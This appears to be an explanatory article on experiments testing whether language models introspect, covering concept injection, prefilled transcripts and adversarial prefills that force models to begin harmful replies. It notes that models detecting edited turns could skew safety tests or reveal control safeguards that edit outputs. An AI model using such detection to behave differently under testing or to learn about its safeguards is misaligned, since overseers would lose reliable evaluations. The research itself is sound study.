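# Editing Activations and Editing Transcripts as Tests of Introspection in Language Models

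## Self-reports and the two places to intervene

Introspection is the ability to observe one's own mental states and reason about them. Large language models produce many sentences that sound introspective. A model will give reasons for recommending one restaurant over another, and it will often name something when a user asks what it is thinking about. A model's statements about its own nature, workings or behaviour are called self-reports. Whether any of them depend on the states they describe is disputed. Since 2025, much of the argument has relied on experiments in which researchers change either the text a model reads or the numbers it computes while reading, then check whether the self-report changes too.

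### Why conversation cannot settle the question

Developers train language models on huge quantities of human writing, including many descriptions of people's inner lives. Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that the training data include demonstrations of introspection. A model can learn from these to sound introspective whether or not it is.

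A confabulation is a plausible self-description that the described state did not cause. The word comes from neuropsychology, where patients with certain brain lesions explain their own behaviour coherently, confidently and sincerely, but wrongly. Healthy people do something similar. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) recounts the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 finding that people asked why they preferred one item to another gave reasons that did not match how they had chosen. The nearest human parallel to the worry about language models is probably the split-brain patient, whose two hemispheres can no longer communicate normally. The hemisphere that controls speech will explain an action that the other one started, even with no access to the cause. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) compares this finding with the written reasoning of models.

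When a model explains an answer, it runs a new computation that starts from the answer already given. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that information about why the model gave that answer may exist somewhere inside it, but the new computation is not guaranteed to use that information. Suppose a model has said "bread" and, when the user asks why, replies that the previous sentence brought a kitchen to mind. The model may have consulted whatever led to the word, or it may have looked at the word "bread" and made up a story that fits. The reply can be identical in both cases, and further questions only produce more text with the same ambiguity.

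If an explanation leaves out a feature of the prompt that researchers know changed the answer, the omission also does not show whether the computation that produced the explanation used that feature.

This problem also occurs in practice. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites several studies in which models' explanations systematically failed to describe the factors behind their decisions. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) examined a model's account of the process behind its own "creative" writing and concluded that the account was not an example of introspection. Some self-reports may still be genuine, but a convincing self-report is weak evidence of introspection.

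### How a model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text, often whole short words. It converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give the description that most later work uses. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in:

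stream after a layer = stream before it + what the layer computed

The stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Whatever a layer writes there stays unless a later layer removes it. The model's activations are the contents of the stream and the intermediate numbers that the layers compute.

Information moves from one token to another through attention. An attention head, one of many small units working in parallel in each layer, computes three vectors from the residual stream at every token: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what this token is looking for, the key what a token has to offer, and the value what it will hand over. The head compares the query at token i with the keys of token i and all the tokens before it, and turns the scores into weights A that add up to one. It then adds a weighted mixture of the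 values v to the stream at token i:

head's output at token i = W (A_i1 v_1 + A_i2 v_2 + … + A_ii v_i)

where W is a matrix of numbers that training has fixed. The sum stops at i because attention in these models only looks backward. Nothing that comes later in a text can alter the keys and values of what came earlier, so the software computes them once and stores them. This store is the key-value cache.

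At the last token of the prompt, the model converts the top of the residual stream into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, say "bread", and appends it to the text. The model then takes "bread" as input at the bottom of the stack, just as it would a word from the user, and computes probabilities for the next token. The token itself contains no record of who chose it. A long reply takes hundreds of these steps.

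A model that has just produced "bread" therefore has two kinds of trace from the moment before. One is the word in the transcript. The other is the cache, which holds keys and values from every layer for every earlier token, including whatever made "bread" likely. Someone who reads only the transcript can't see the cache, so a model could in principle have privileged access, meaning information about its own states that such a reader lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares this to hunger, which you notice without watching yourself but which other people have to infer from your face or words. Unlike the speaking hemisphere of a split-brain patient, a language model has a working connection to its earlier states, but it is an open empirical question whether it uses that connection when it reports on itself.

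### Editing the word and editing the numbers

In one of Lindsey's set-ups, the experimenter shows the model a line such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall" and asks what word comes to mind. Without any intervention, the model might answer "frame".

In a transcript edit, the experimenter writes "bread" where the model's reply should go. This inserted text is called a prefill, and the model processes it as part of its own turn. Because attention runs only backward, the activations over the painting sentence stay the same and contain no special preparation for "bread". The activations from "bread" onward differ because the model is now reading a different text. A transcript edit therefore changes activations only through words that any reader can see.

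An activation edit leaves the words alone. While the model processes the painting sentence, the experimenter's software adds a "bread" vector to the residual stream at some layer:

x → x + α · v_bread

Here x is the stream at one token, and α, the injection strength, sets the size of the addition. To get the vector, Lindsey records the activations just before a model responds to "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average over a hundred other words, leaving a direction related to bread in particular. Adding such a concept vector and asking the model about its internal state is called concept injection. The layers above the edit compute altered keys and values from the altered stream, and these go into the cache. The transcript still mentions a painting and a wall, but not bread.

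The effect of an edit can persist after the edit ends. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) add the vector for one of nine concepts, such as "bread", only while the model processes an opening exchange whose wording they have fixed in advance. They then switch the vector off and ask whether anyone injected a concept. By then, the only trace of the edit is in the cached keys and values.

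Editing the activations can change the text too, though. A model with a strong bread vector in its stream tends to start writing about bread, and it can then infer the edit from its own words. Experimenters have to prevent this deliberately. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues do so by fixing the first exchange. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, alter the activations at one of ten labelled tokens, or at none, and take the model's answer from its scores for the first token of the reply, before it has written anything that could reveal the edit.

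Activation edits are useful because they can change a model's internal state without changing the visible text, which a transcript edit cannot do. An experimenter can also combine the two by writing "bread" into the reply and adding the bread vector to the activations before it, then asking the model whether it meant to say that.

### What would count as introspection

Lindsey proposes four criteria that a model's description of its internal state must meet to demonstrate what he calls introspective awareness. Each criterion excludes cases that could satisfy the earlier ones.

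The first requirement for a self-report is accuracy. Models often claim knowledge they do not have and misdescribe how they do calculations.

A model can describe itself accurately without introspecting. For example, a model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" says so because its developers trained it to, and it did not need to inspect anything. Lindsey's second criterion, grounding, therefore requires that the description depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different description. Concept injection tests this criterion more directly than the others, because the experimenter changes the state and can see whether the report changes with it.

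The third criterion, internality, requires that the state influence the report without going through the model's own output. Suppose an experimenter steers a model so strongly that it cannot stop talking about bread. After a few sentences, the model may remark that it seems to have bread on its mind. The remark is accurate and depends on the injected state, but the model could have inferred it from reading its own reply, as any other reader could.

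Not all researchers accept the internality requirement. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly the software draws each token, and Comșa and Shanahan count a model that correctly infers its own temperature as a minimal case of introspection. Their definition requires an accurate report and a causal link between the state and the report, and both are present. But the software applies the temperature after the last layer has finished, so the setting can reach the model only through the drawn tokens, which others can also read. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) tested this objection by comparing a model's judgement of its own temperature with the judgements of other models that saw the same prompt and sentence. They reasoned that real access to an internal state should give the first model an advantage. The prompt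 can also supply a clue, since a model that has just written a "factual" sentence on request generally reports a low temperature, according to *In-Context Neurofeedback*. Internality seems the right requirement here, because without it a careful reader of transcripts would qualify as introspecting on the model.

The fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to define. Lindsey requires the model to first represent its state as a state (something like "a thought about love", not just "love") and then derive its report from that representation. He imagines an experimenter who asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and the stimulation then produces "love". The sentence is accurate and grounded, and its cause is internal, but it fails the fourth criterion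 because the model registered nothing about its own state before the last word. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives a more ordinary example of the same gap. A model that classifies the sentiment of a film review also reads its hidden states, but nobody calls that introspection.

Lindsey says he does not demonstrate such a representation directly. His evidence is indirect and depends on how he words the question. A bread vector pushes a model toward saying "bread", but there is no obvious reason it would push the model toward saying "yes". If the model answers "yes" when asked whether it notices an injected thought, and "no" when there is none, then some step must have turned the presence of the bread concept into information about the model's own state. Singh and colleagues dispute that this step has to be such a representation.

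A model might meet these criteria for only some of its states and in some contexts, so they do not divide models into those that introspect and those that do not. They also cover only verbal reports. People who cannot speak presumably still introspect, and a model might likewise have registered an internal state without reporting it.

The term "introspection" is often used for two related abilities as well. Self-prediction is a model's ability to say how it would respond to a hypothetical prompt. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) call this introspection in *Looking Inward*, while Lindsey prefers "self-modelling". Knowledge of learned tendencies is a model's ability to describe a lasting disposition, as when a model trained to prefer risky bets describes itself as risk-seeking. Activation edits test whether a model can report what is going on inside it at the moment of the question, which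 neither ability requires. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) still uses the term in the wider sense, defining introspection as reasoning over a model's own policy, meaning the way it tends to respond.

None of the experiments tests for consciousness. A report that met all four criteria would show that information about an internal state had reached the model's words by an internal route, but theories of consciousness differ on what that would mean. In higher-order theories, metacognitive representation is necessary for conscious experience, though perhaps not sufficient. In theories that tie experience to biology, it may be irrelevant. Lindsey advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from his results, and Comșa and Shanahan presume that their minimal case of introspection involves no conscious experience.

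## Why a changed transcript leaves the source of a self-report uncertain

Suppose an experimenter inserts the word "bread" into a model's last reply, which responded to a sentence about a painting, and the model then says it did not mean to write that word. The report is accurate and depends on the edit. But it is hard to tell what the model based the report on, because any reader of the transcript would find "bread" a strange response.

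### The argument for holding the text fixed

The case against relying on transcript edits has four steps.

1. Training has fixed the model's weights, so the transcript determines the activations. If T is the transcript and h stands for everything the model computes while reading it, then h = f(T), and f is the same function every time (apart from small rounding differences). Chance enters only when the software draws a token, and that token then becomes part of T.
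2. An experimenter who works only on the text therefore cannot change h without changing T.
3. Whatever the model reports afterwards may be an inference from the change in T.
4. An activation edit changes h while T stays the same. If the reports differ between edited and unedited trials, the text cannot explain the difference.

A language model processes text by computing activations, so every report trivially depends on them. To count as introspection, a report must also use information about the model's internal state that a competent reader could not work out from the text. When the state and the text change together, a model that uses such information and a model that relies only on the text may give the same reports, and more trials of the same kind will not distinguish them.

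A made-up example shows what holding the text fixed buys. An experimenter runs 200 trials with the same prompt, word for word. In 100 of them the software injects a concept vector, and the other 100 are controls. Someone who sees only the prompt has nothing to go on. If this reader guesses "injected" with probability p on every trial, the expected number of correct guesses is

100p + 100(1 − p) = 100

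out of 200, which is 50% whatever p is. A model that always claims an injection also scores 50%, with 100 hits and 100 false positives. Now suppose the model reports an injection in 20 of the injected trials and in none of the controls. It is right on 20 + 100 = 120 trials, or 60%.

The model misses four injections out of five, but all 20 of its reports fall on injected trials. If the reports had fallen on trials at random, the chance of that would be about one in three million. These numbers are close to those Lindsey reports for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which had a success rate of about 20% at the best layer and strength, with no false positives in 100 control trials.

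The same test can be run with a prefill instead of an injection. In 100 trials, the experimenter writes "Bread." where the model would have acknowledged the instructions, and in the other 100 the reply is "Ok." A reader who sees only the transcript can score 100% by flagging every "Bread." A model that scores 60%, or even 100%, has done no better than this reader, so neither score is evidence that the model has access to an internal state.

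Models do not necessarily use such a clue. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and in one condition replaced the model's "Ok." with a concept word such as "Bread." When there was no injection, neither model claimed one, so these models were not treating a strange word in their own turn as a sign of an injected thought. Showing this required an extra condition, and the result covers only two models and one prompt. Experiments that keep the text identical don't need this check because the text contains no such clue.

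The fixed-text design can also give a negative result. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight models with downloadable weights whether something had altered their computation, and compared their answers with those from sham runs, in which nothing had been altered. No model beat chance. The pooled AUROC was 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is roughly the probability that a randomly chosen edited trial gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen sham. The activations did contain the information, since a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, identified the edited runs with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy in the two models where it was tested.

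### Competing definitions of introspection

Whether an edited transcript can reveal introspection depends partly on how introspection is defined. Comșa and Shanahan require only that a report be accurate and causally linked to what it describes. Song and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, also require introspection to be more reliable than any process that needs no more computation and is available to a third party "without special knowledge of the situation".

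A thermometer example motivates the stricter definition. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them, shows them the reading and asks whether they have a fever. The person answers correctly, and the answer depends causally on their body temperature, but nobody would call this introspection. In the test of whether models can judge their own temperature setting, the sentence that a model has just written corresponds to the thermometer. The four GPT and Gemini models did no better than chance at judging their own setting, and no better than other models did.

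Comșa and Shanahan point out that one could hand a conversation to a different model, which would continue it as if it had taken part from the start. They worry that the reporter may then not be a single entity, and they limit the problem by asking for the sentence and the self-report within one reply. That restriction does not help with privileged access, because a single reply can be handed to another model as easily as several can.

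Both kinds of edit can produce reports that satisfy Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection. A model that reads "Bread." in its own turn and correctly says that it had been set to write something else has given an accurate report with a causal chain behind it. Under the stricter definition, that report doesn't count unless the model is more accurate than an outsider who reads the same text. A model that detects an injection while the text is held fixed passes against any outsider who has only the text, because that outsider cannot do better than 50%.

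An outsider who can see the activations could run a linear probe, which adds almost no computation to running the model, and Ferrara's probes would easily beat a model that scores 60%. Read literally, Song and colleagues' definition might therefore exclude most successful reports of injected concepts. A probe trained on labelled examples of the same edit probably counts as special knowledge, but their definition is unclear on this point.

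*In-Context Neurofeedback* avoids the difficulty by specifying what the outside observer knows. A model has strict privileged access to a quantity if an observer who knows only the input and output texts cannot reliably recover it, but the model can, because its internal states encode it. Singh and colleagues set a similar condition for any test of introspection, requiring that the right answer depend on features of the hidden states that nobody can recover from the input alone. Their version is the most useful for comparing the two kinds of edit, because keeping the text fixed is meant to satisfy it.

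### Internal labels that a reader can guess

It is easy to believe that an experiment meets this condition when it does not. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted neurofeedback, a technique from neuroscience in which people watch a live readout of their own brain activity and learn to change it. Their version for language models starts from sentences that describe moral and immoral acts. For each sentence they average the model's activations over the tokens, project the average onto a chosen direction w, and turn the resulting number into a label:

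label = 1 if w · (average activation) is above a cut-off, otherwise 0

Researchers show the model a series of labeled sentences, without saying what the labels mean, and ask it to label a new sentence.

Li and colleagues took one of their directions from a logistic regression trained to separate moral sentences from immoral ones. The others were principal components, which are ordered by how much the activations vary along them, starting with the most. Llama-3.1-8B improved with more examples. It did best on the moral direction, and better on early principal components than on late ones. Li and colleagues concluded that language models can monitor and report some of their activations, within a "metacognitive space" far smaller than the full space.

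The activations in this experiment differ from sentence to sentence because the sentences differ, not because of an edit. Each label is therefore a function of its sentence, and a reader may be able to guess it. For the moral direction, you could do the task yourself by noticing, after a few examples, that one label goes with decent acts and the other with cruel ones.

Singh and colleagues reran the task with two controls. For the moral direction, they shuffled the moral and immoral tags before training the regression. Labels computed from the resulting direction still describe the model's activations, but they no longer match anything a reader would notice. The model's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. For the principal components, the researchers trained linear probes on the input embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for its tokens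 before the first layer. With comparable numbers of examples, the probes matched or exceeded the model's accuracy.

The embedding probe weakens the case for privileged access more than the shuffled labels do. Li and colleagues had already found that the model does worse on directions that explain little of the variation in its activations, and they suspected that a direction also has to be meaningful for the model to do well. A model with real but narrow access could therefore fail on the shuffled labels too. That defence is weaker against the embedding probe, since a table of words and a weighted sum would have done about as well as the model. This doesn't prove that the model used the words. Singh and colleagues claim only that success on this task does not require privileged access, and they allow that another version of the task might.

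They found the same problem in a more elaborate experiment. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, studied models with two rival answers in play. They might tell a model that the capital of France is New York and then ask it for the capital of France. While the model reasons, they take its activation vector at one layer and one position, paste it over the placeholder in a separate prompt ("Sure, I'll tell you about x") and let the model continue. If the continuation mentions Paris, the vector scores 1 for Paris, and otherwise 0. They repeat this across layers and positions. The Belief Dominance of an answer b during a generated text g is the average score:

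BD(g, b) = (sum of the scores for b over all positions and layers) / (number of positions × number of layers)

They sort these values into low, middle and high, show the model 30 labelled examples, and ask it to label new cases. A guesser would be right 33% of the time, and the models often did better. Singh and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the input embeddings of just two names from each case, the subject of the question and the false answer ("France" and "Rome", say). The probe saw nothing else of the prompt, so it had no sign that there was a conflict at all. These are the accuracies on the factual questions:

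| | Llama 70B, true answer | Llama 70B, false answer | Gemma 27B, true answer | Gemma 27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model labelling itself (Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues) | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Probe on two names (Singh and colleagues) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The comparison somewhat favors the probe, which learned from half of 900 cases while the model had 30 examples. The figures show that the two names carry enough information to reach the model's accuracy, but not that an outsider could have reached it with 30 examples. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probe picks up something as simple as how common the names are.

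Li and colleagues also claimed that models can control their activations. In one version of their task, the model must write a sentence that will earn a given label, which it can do by writing about something kind. *In-Context Neurofeedback* prevents this by requiring the model to output the same sentence on each of 50 turns. The model gets back only a score computed from its activations, and the text gives no indication of what the score measures. In the sentiment experiment, the internal measure of positivity rose over the turns whether the score rewarded positivity, rewarded negativity, or was random. Across four models and three datasets, some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent.

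### Surprise that only one model can measure

So far the argument has treated "visible in the text" as if it meant "visible to any reader", and that is too quick. Suppose the experimenter changes a model's reply about the crooked painting from "frame" to "nail". Both are reasonable words to think of. But this particular model may have given "frame" a probability of 0.6 and "nail" a probability of 0.001, while another model would have had them the other way round. The usual measure of surprise is

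surprise = −log₂ p(word given the text before it)

which comes to about 0.7 bits for "frame" and 10 bits for "nail". Everyone who reads the transcript sees the word "nail", but nobody can read the 10 bits off the page. Calculating them takes the model's weights.

A transcript edit can carry private information, but only relative to readers who lack the model's weights. Anyone with a copy could run the model on the transcript and recover the information. Experimenters, including those who study whether models recognise prefilled text, have to measure how well outsiders detect the edits. If a model catches 70% of the swapped words and the best outside guesser catches 55% from the same text, the 15-point difference needs an explanation.

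Independent observers of a model's visible output are rarer than they should be. In his survey of related work, Ferrara found that some studies had no outside observer. In the others, the observer mostly saw only the model's input or was the same steered model answering a question about someone else. He found only one independent observer of the visible output, in Song and colleagues' temperature test. His own design includes such an observer, but he says the figures he reports come from the weakest kind of observer.

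Comparisons with other models trained on the same task suggest that models have some privileged access to themselves. Binder and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour did. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an observer that shares its weights with the assistant it answers questions about, compares it with two larger models trained on the same data, and presents the result as evidence that privileged access improves oversight.

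An advantage of this kind can have mundane causes. Binder's model may work out what it would say and derive its answer from that, which uses private information but involves no monitoring. Singh and colleagues make a related point about studies that train models to explain their own activations. A model already works in its own representational space, while another model has to learn to translate, so the first may do better for architectural reasons. Training can also create an ability that was not there before. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) leaves open whether models have privileged access without fine-tuning, and suggests testing this by training a different model to predict the first one's responses. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions,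 but is neither universal nor reliable.

The objection is therefore partly right. A changed transcript leaves the source of a report uncertain by default, but an experimenter can reduce the uncertainty by testing how well outsiders do with the same transcript. Some uncertainty remains because an untested outsider might do better than those tested. Keeping the text fixed avoids this problem, since no outsider, tested or not, can then score above 50% from the text alone.

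### When the injected model starts to write

In a concept-injection experiment, injected and control trials start with the same prompt, so at first a reader of the transcript cannot tell them apart. The replies soon diverge, and an injected model may then infer the edit from its own words.

Under Lindsey's internality criterion, a self-report counts only if the model makes it before the concept shows in its output. He argues that his successful examples qualify, because the model reports noticing an injected thought before its words could have revealed the concept. Checking for the concept word is not quite enough, because a strong injection can also garble a reply without naming anything, and garbled text is a clue that something was injected.

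Taking the answer from the first token is safest. Singh and colleagues tell the model to begin with a number representing its verdict, so it gives the verdict before writing anything else. In his immediate condition, Ferrara asks the question before the model has produced any output for its task. In his delayed condition, the model does the task first and then reflects with its own output in view. A variant removes the task prompt and output before the model reflects, which separates the effect of the delay from the effect of the model reading its own output.

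Taking the answer this early prevents a model from reporting an injection if it needs to reason in writing first. If the experimenter lets it write, the remedy is the same as for a transcript edit, which is to show an outsider everything up to the report, but not the report itself, and measure how often the outsider answers correctly.

### What a fixed text cannot rule out

If the text is fixed and the answer comes early enough, a difference between injected and control trials shows that the report depends causally on the activations, but not necessarily that the model was reporting on them.

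Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked models to label their own Belief Dominance, and also ran an activation edit in which they injected a hidden state that encoded the false answer and kept the text constant. In Gemma, the share of "high" labels for the false answer rose from 17% to 47% on factual questions, and the share of "low" labels fell from 54% to 20%. Reading the text could not have produced this shift, since the text had not changed, and they took the shift as evidence that the model monitors its own beliefs. Singh and colleagues reply that the model may be computing its label from the two names, much as their probe does, and that the injection would disturb this computation too. The label would then depend on the edited activations without being a report about them. Their reply seems right on this evidence.

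Lederman and Mahowald's controls show how an injection can change a model's answer without the model detecting the injection. At one setting where Qwen3-235B was good at detecting injections, they asked it other questions while the injection was running. In 29% of trials it said that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to say that someone had injected a thought into a different model as into itself. The detection rate at the better layers was still higher than all of these rates, so they think that some introspection remains. But at other layers, some of the apparent detection may come from the injection pushing the model towards answering "yes".

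Even a perfect detection score would not show that a model's report is a thought about its internal state. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a hidden state exceeds a threshold. Such a rule could detect injections reliably, with identical text in every trial and no help from any reader. They compare this kind of mechanism to the bimetallic strip in an old thermostat, which bends as the room warms. The bend depends on the temperature but is a poor candidate for a thought about it, and an experimenter can't tell whether a model's "yes" is any different by holding the transcript fixed.

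## What edited transcripts can measure

An experimenter needs a model's weights to inject a concept, but only needs to be able to write in the model's turn to edit a transcript. Some companies allow this through the interfaces they sell, so outsiders can test commercial models without access to their weights. These tests necessarily change the text, and they measure how well a model recognises words it did not write, by whatever means.

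Researchers can't edit transcripts for every model, though. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested 75 combinations of model and provider in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, and only 23 reliably continued a half-finished reply instead of starting a new one. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) had to leave the leading closed models out of *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* because their interfaces do not accept edits to a model's reasoning.

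Experimenters can make the edit at different moments. In one design, they insert a prefill, let the model continue from it, and ask about it in the next turn. In another, they swap words while the model is writing its answer and ask nothing, so any comment on the swap is unprompted. In a third, they alter the chain of thought, the reasoning some models write before they answer, and ask the model whether anyone changed it.

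### Harmful replies that a model did not choose

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested ten open-weight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,085 harmful requests. In the control condition, the model answered freely. In the prefill condition, the researchers forced its reply to begin as if it were going along with the request, and the model wrote the rest. They then asked "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?", a question they took from Lindsey, and sorted the answers into those that claimed the reply as intended and those that rejected it. Their measure is the recognition gap:

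recognition gap = P(claim | control) − P(claim | prefill)

A model that claims everything has a gap of zero, and so does a model that apologises for everything.

The main results cover only the prompts where the prefill changed whether the reply was safe, as judged by a separate classifier. On these prompts, the models claimed 25.3% of the prefilled replies on average. They also claimed only about 48% of the replies they had written freely, so failing to claim a prefilled reply doesn't show that a model detected the prefill. Several of these models call almost any reply an accident, including their own. Qwen3-4B, for example, claimed only 5.9% of its prefilled replies and 14.2% of those it had written freely.

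The table lists seven of the ten models, with claim rates for the restricted set of prompts and the gap in percentage points for both sets.

| Model | Own replies claimed | Prefilled replies claimed | Gap | Gap on all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 86.8% | 12.7% | 74.1 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.2% | 13.0% | 42.2 | 22.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2% | 8.9% | 34.3 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.0% | 50.4% | 33.6 | 0.1 |
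| Gemma-3-27B | 45.1% | 28.0% | 17.1 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.4% | 23.4% | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.9% | 77.1% | −9.2 | −5.4 |

Qwen3-14B did best by a wide margin, but even its gap falls from 74.1 to 41.8 points when all the prompts are included. The gap grew with size among the Gemma models, but the largest Llama and Qwen models both did worse than smaller models from the same family.

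The restriction also creates a problem, because in most of the selected cases the free reply was presumably a refusal and the prefilled one was harmful. A model could therefore produce a large gap by accepting refusals as its own and disowning harmful replies, without detecting which replies it had written.

Nguyen and colleagues used harmless prefills to test whether the gap came from the harmful content or from the insertion itself. They began the model's reply to a harmful request with the opening of its own answer to an unrelated general-knowledge question, such as one about photosynthesis. Qwen3-14B labeled 84.1% of these replies as intended, compared with 83.9% of the replies it wrote without a prefill. Its large gap on harmful prefills therefore seems to reflect the harm rather than the insertion. The researchers also removed the internal direction most associated with refusing harmful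 requests from six models, and the gap shrank to within six percentage points of zero in all of them. This suggests that the signal depends largely on refusal mechanisms, although removing a random direction also shrank the gap in some models.

Gemma-3-27B's gap instead grew from 13.1 points with harmful prefills to 34.2 with harmless ones, so the model must have been responding to something other than harm. It could have been responding to a sign of the insertion, but it could also have noticed that the opening was irrelevant, which any reader could easily spot.

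The wording of the question also matters. When asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", the Qwen models with 8 billion or more parameters answered no almost every time, with or without a prefill, so their gap on this question was zero. They still answered no when instructed to act gullible, insecure and quick to assume a mistake. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B did better, with gaps of 24.1 and 26.6 points.

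Qwen3-14B therefore tends to say that it did not intend a harmful reply and that nobody interfered with it. These answers are compatible, since people sometimes say things they did not mean to say. But if the model had detected the insertion, it should have reported tampering when asked. The simplest reading is that it treats the reply as its own mistake.

Training on the intention question widened the intention gap in all six models between 8 and 32 billion parameters, but it did not produce a more general ability. The tampering gap did not improve, and it worsened in the three models that had a clear one before training. The training also made most models more likely to go along with a harmful prefill.

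### Prefills about harmless preferences

Whether a model can tell that its earlier turns were edited matters for safety testing. Some tests insert earlier turns in which the model has begun to misbehave, then check whether it continues. If the model stops because it recognises that it didn't write those turns, developers may overestimate how well it would behave after misconduct of its own. Detection also matters for AI control, the study of how to use a model safely when its developers cannot trust it. Some control methods edit or replace the model's outputs, and a model that noticed could learn something about the safeguards around it.

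Wang and colleagues wanted to separate recognition from a dislike of harmful content, so they used trivial choices, such as indie or blockbuster games. They wrote 1,527 questions, rephrased each seven times, and kept only those on which a given model made the same choice every time. They then inserted text arguing for one of the options into the model's reasoning, the first 25 words or so of its answer, or a complete earlier turn. The model itself had written the text under instruction, or another model had paraphrased it. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

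Eight models had enough stable preferences to take part. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged none of its unedited replies and between 9% and 35% of the prefills that argued against its preference, depending on where the text was inserted. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on edited and unedited trials, so Opus 4.5's best score is about (35 + 100) / 2 = 67.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Four of the eight models, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, flagged almost nothing.

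These figures are closer to a lower bound than an upper bound. Claude Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning rose to 96% when it could reason before answering, but its accuracy fell in every condition when the question no longer mentioned prefill attacks.

Wang and colleagues also measured resistance, meaning that the model's final answer moved away from the position in the prefill. Across models, resistance was almost uncorrelated with flagging the prefill. When the prefill was the opening of an answer, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged it but still went along with it in 28% of trials. When the prefill was an earlier turn, the model returned to its usual choice without flagging anything, also in 28% of trials.

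Flagging and resistance also depend on different features of the prefill. When another model had paraphrased the prefill, keeping the arguments but changing the voice, the odds of flagging were nearly five times higher for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 23 times higher for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Paraphrasing had little consistent effect on resistance. Across the eight models, the odds of resistance were between 6 and 32 times higher when the prefill opposed the model's preference. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception on flagging, which depended on whether the prefill opposed its preference rather than on style.

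Resistance is therefore poor evidence of recognition. A model with a stable preference for indie games can return to them whether or not it noticed that someone had argued for blockbusters. Flagging is better evidence, but in the Claude models it depends heavily on style, and anyone who knows how Claude writes could use the same cue.

The reasons Claude Opus 4.5 gave for flagging text also mostly concern visible features of the text. For inserted reasoning, it cited an odd structure in 97% of its explanations, chiefly a visible marker for the start of reasoning, which it rarely prints when answering casual questions. The researchers had to put the marker in the visible reply because they could not edit the hidden reasoning. For an inserted opening, the model mostly cited a voice that did not sound like its own, or a claim to have tasted or felt something. These self-reports may be confabulated,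 but the paraphrasing experiment supports the ones about voice.

Realistic transcripts contain even more clues. In one safety test built on earlier misconduct, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the inserted turns. It is hard to get the model to produce comparable misconduct, so nobody knows how often it would disown misconduct of its own. It was good at separating its own work from other models' work on records of software repair, but near chance on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim a repair as their own if it had succeeded. In some transcripts, the testing software had accidentally added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason for its verdict. Removing the tags changed how often it disowned the text.

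### Noticing without being asked

All of these results depend on asking the models about the edits. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced turns in ordinary conversations and tested 14 models. Claude Opus 4.6 did best when asked about the replacement, with an AUROC of 0.80. But when the researchers just told the models to continue, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the replaced turn.

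*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tests whether models react unprompted to edits in their own output. It avoids yes-or-no questions because models tend to answer yes, which can pass for detection. A model answers a simple factual question, and every time it writes "the", the software replaces the word with another one, such as "scarf" or "canoe". The model then continues from the altered text. With 100 questions and 101 substitutes, each of 19 open-weight models went through 10,100 trials. A jury of three of the 19 models read the replies and decided by majority whether the tested model had remarked on the odd word, said that someone or something had substituted a word, still given the correct answer, or become incoherent.

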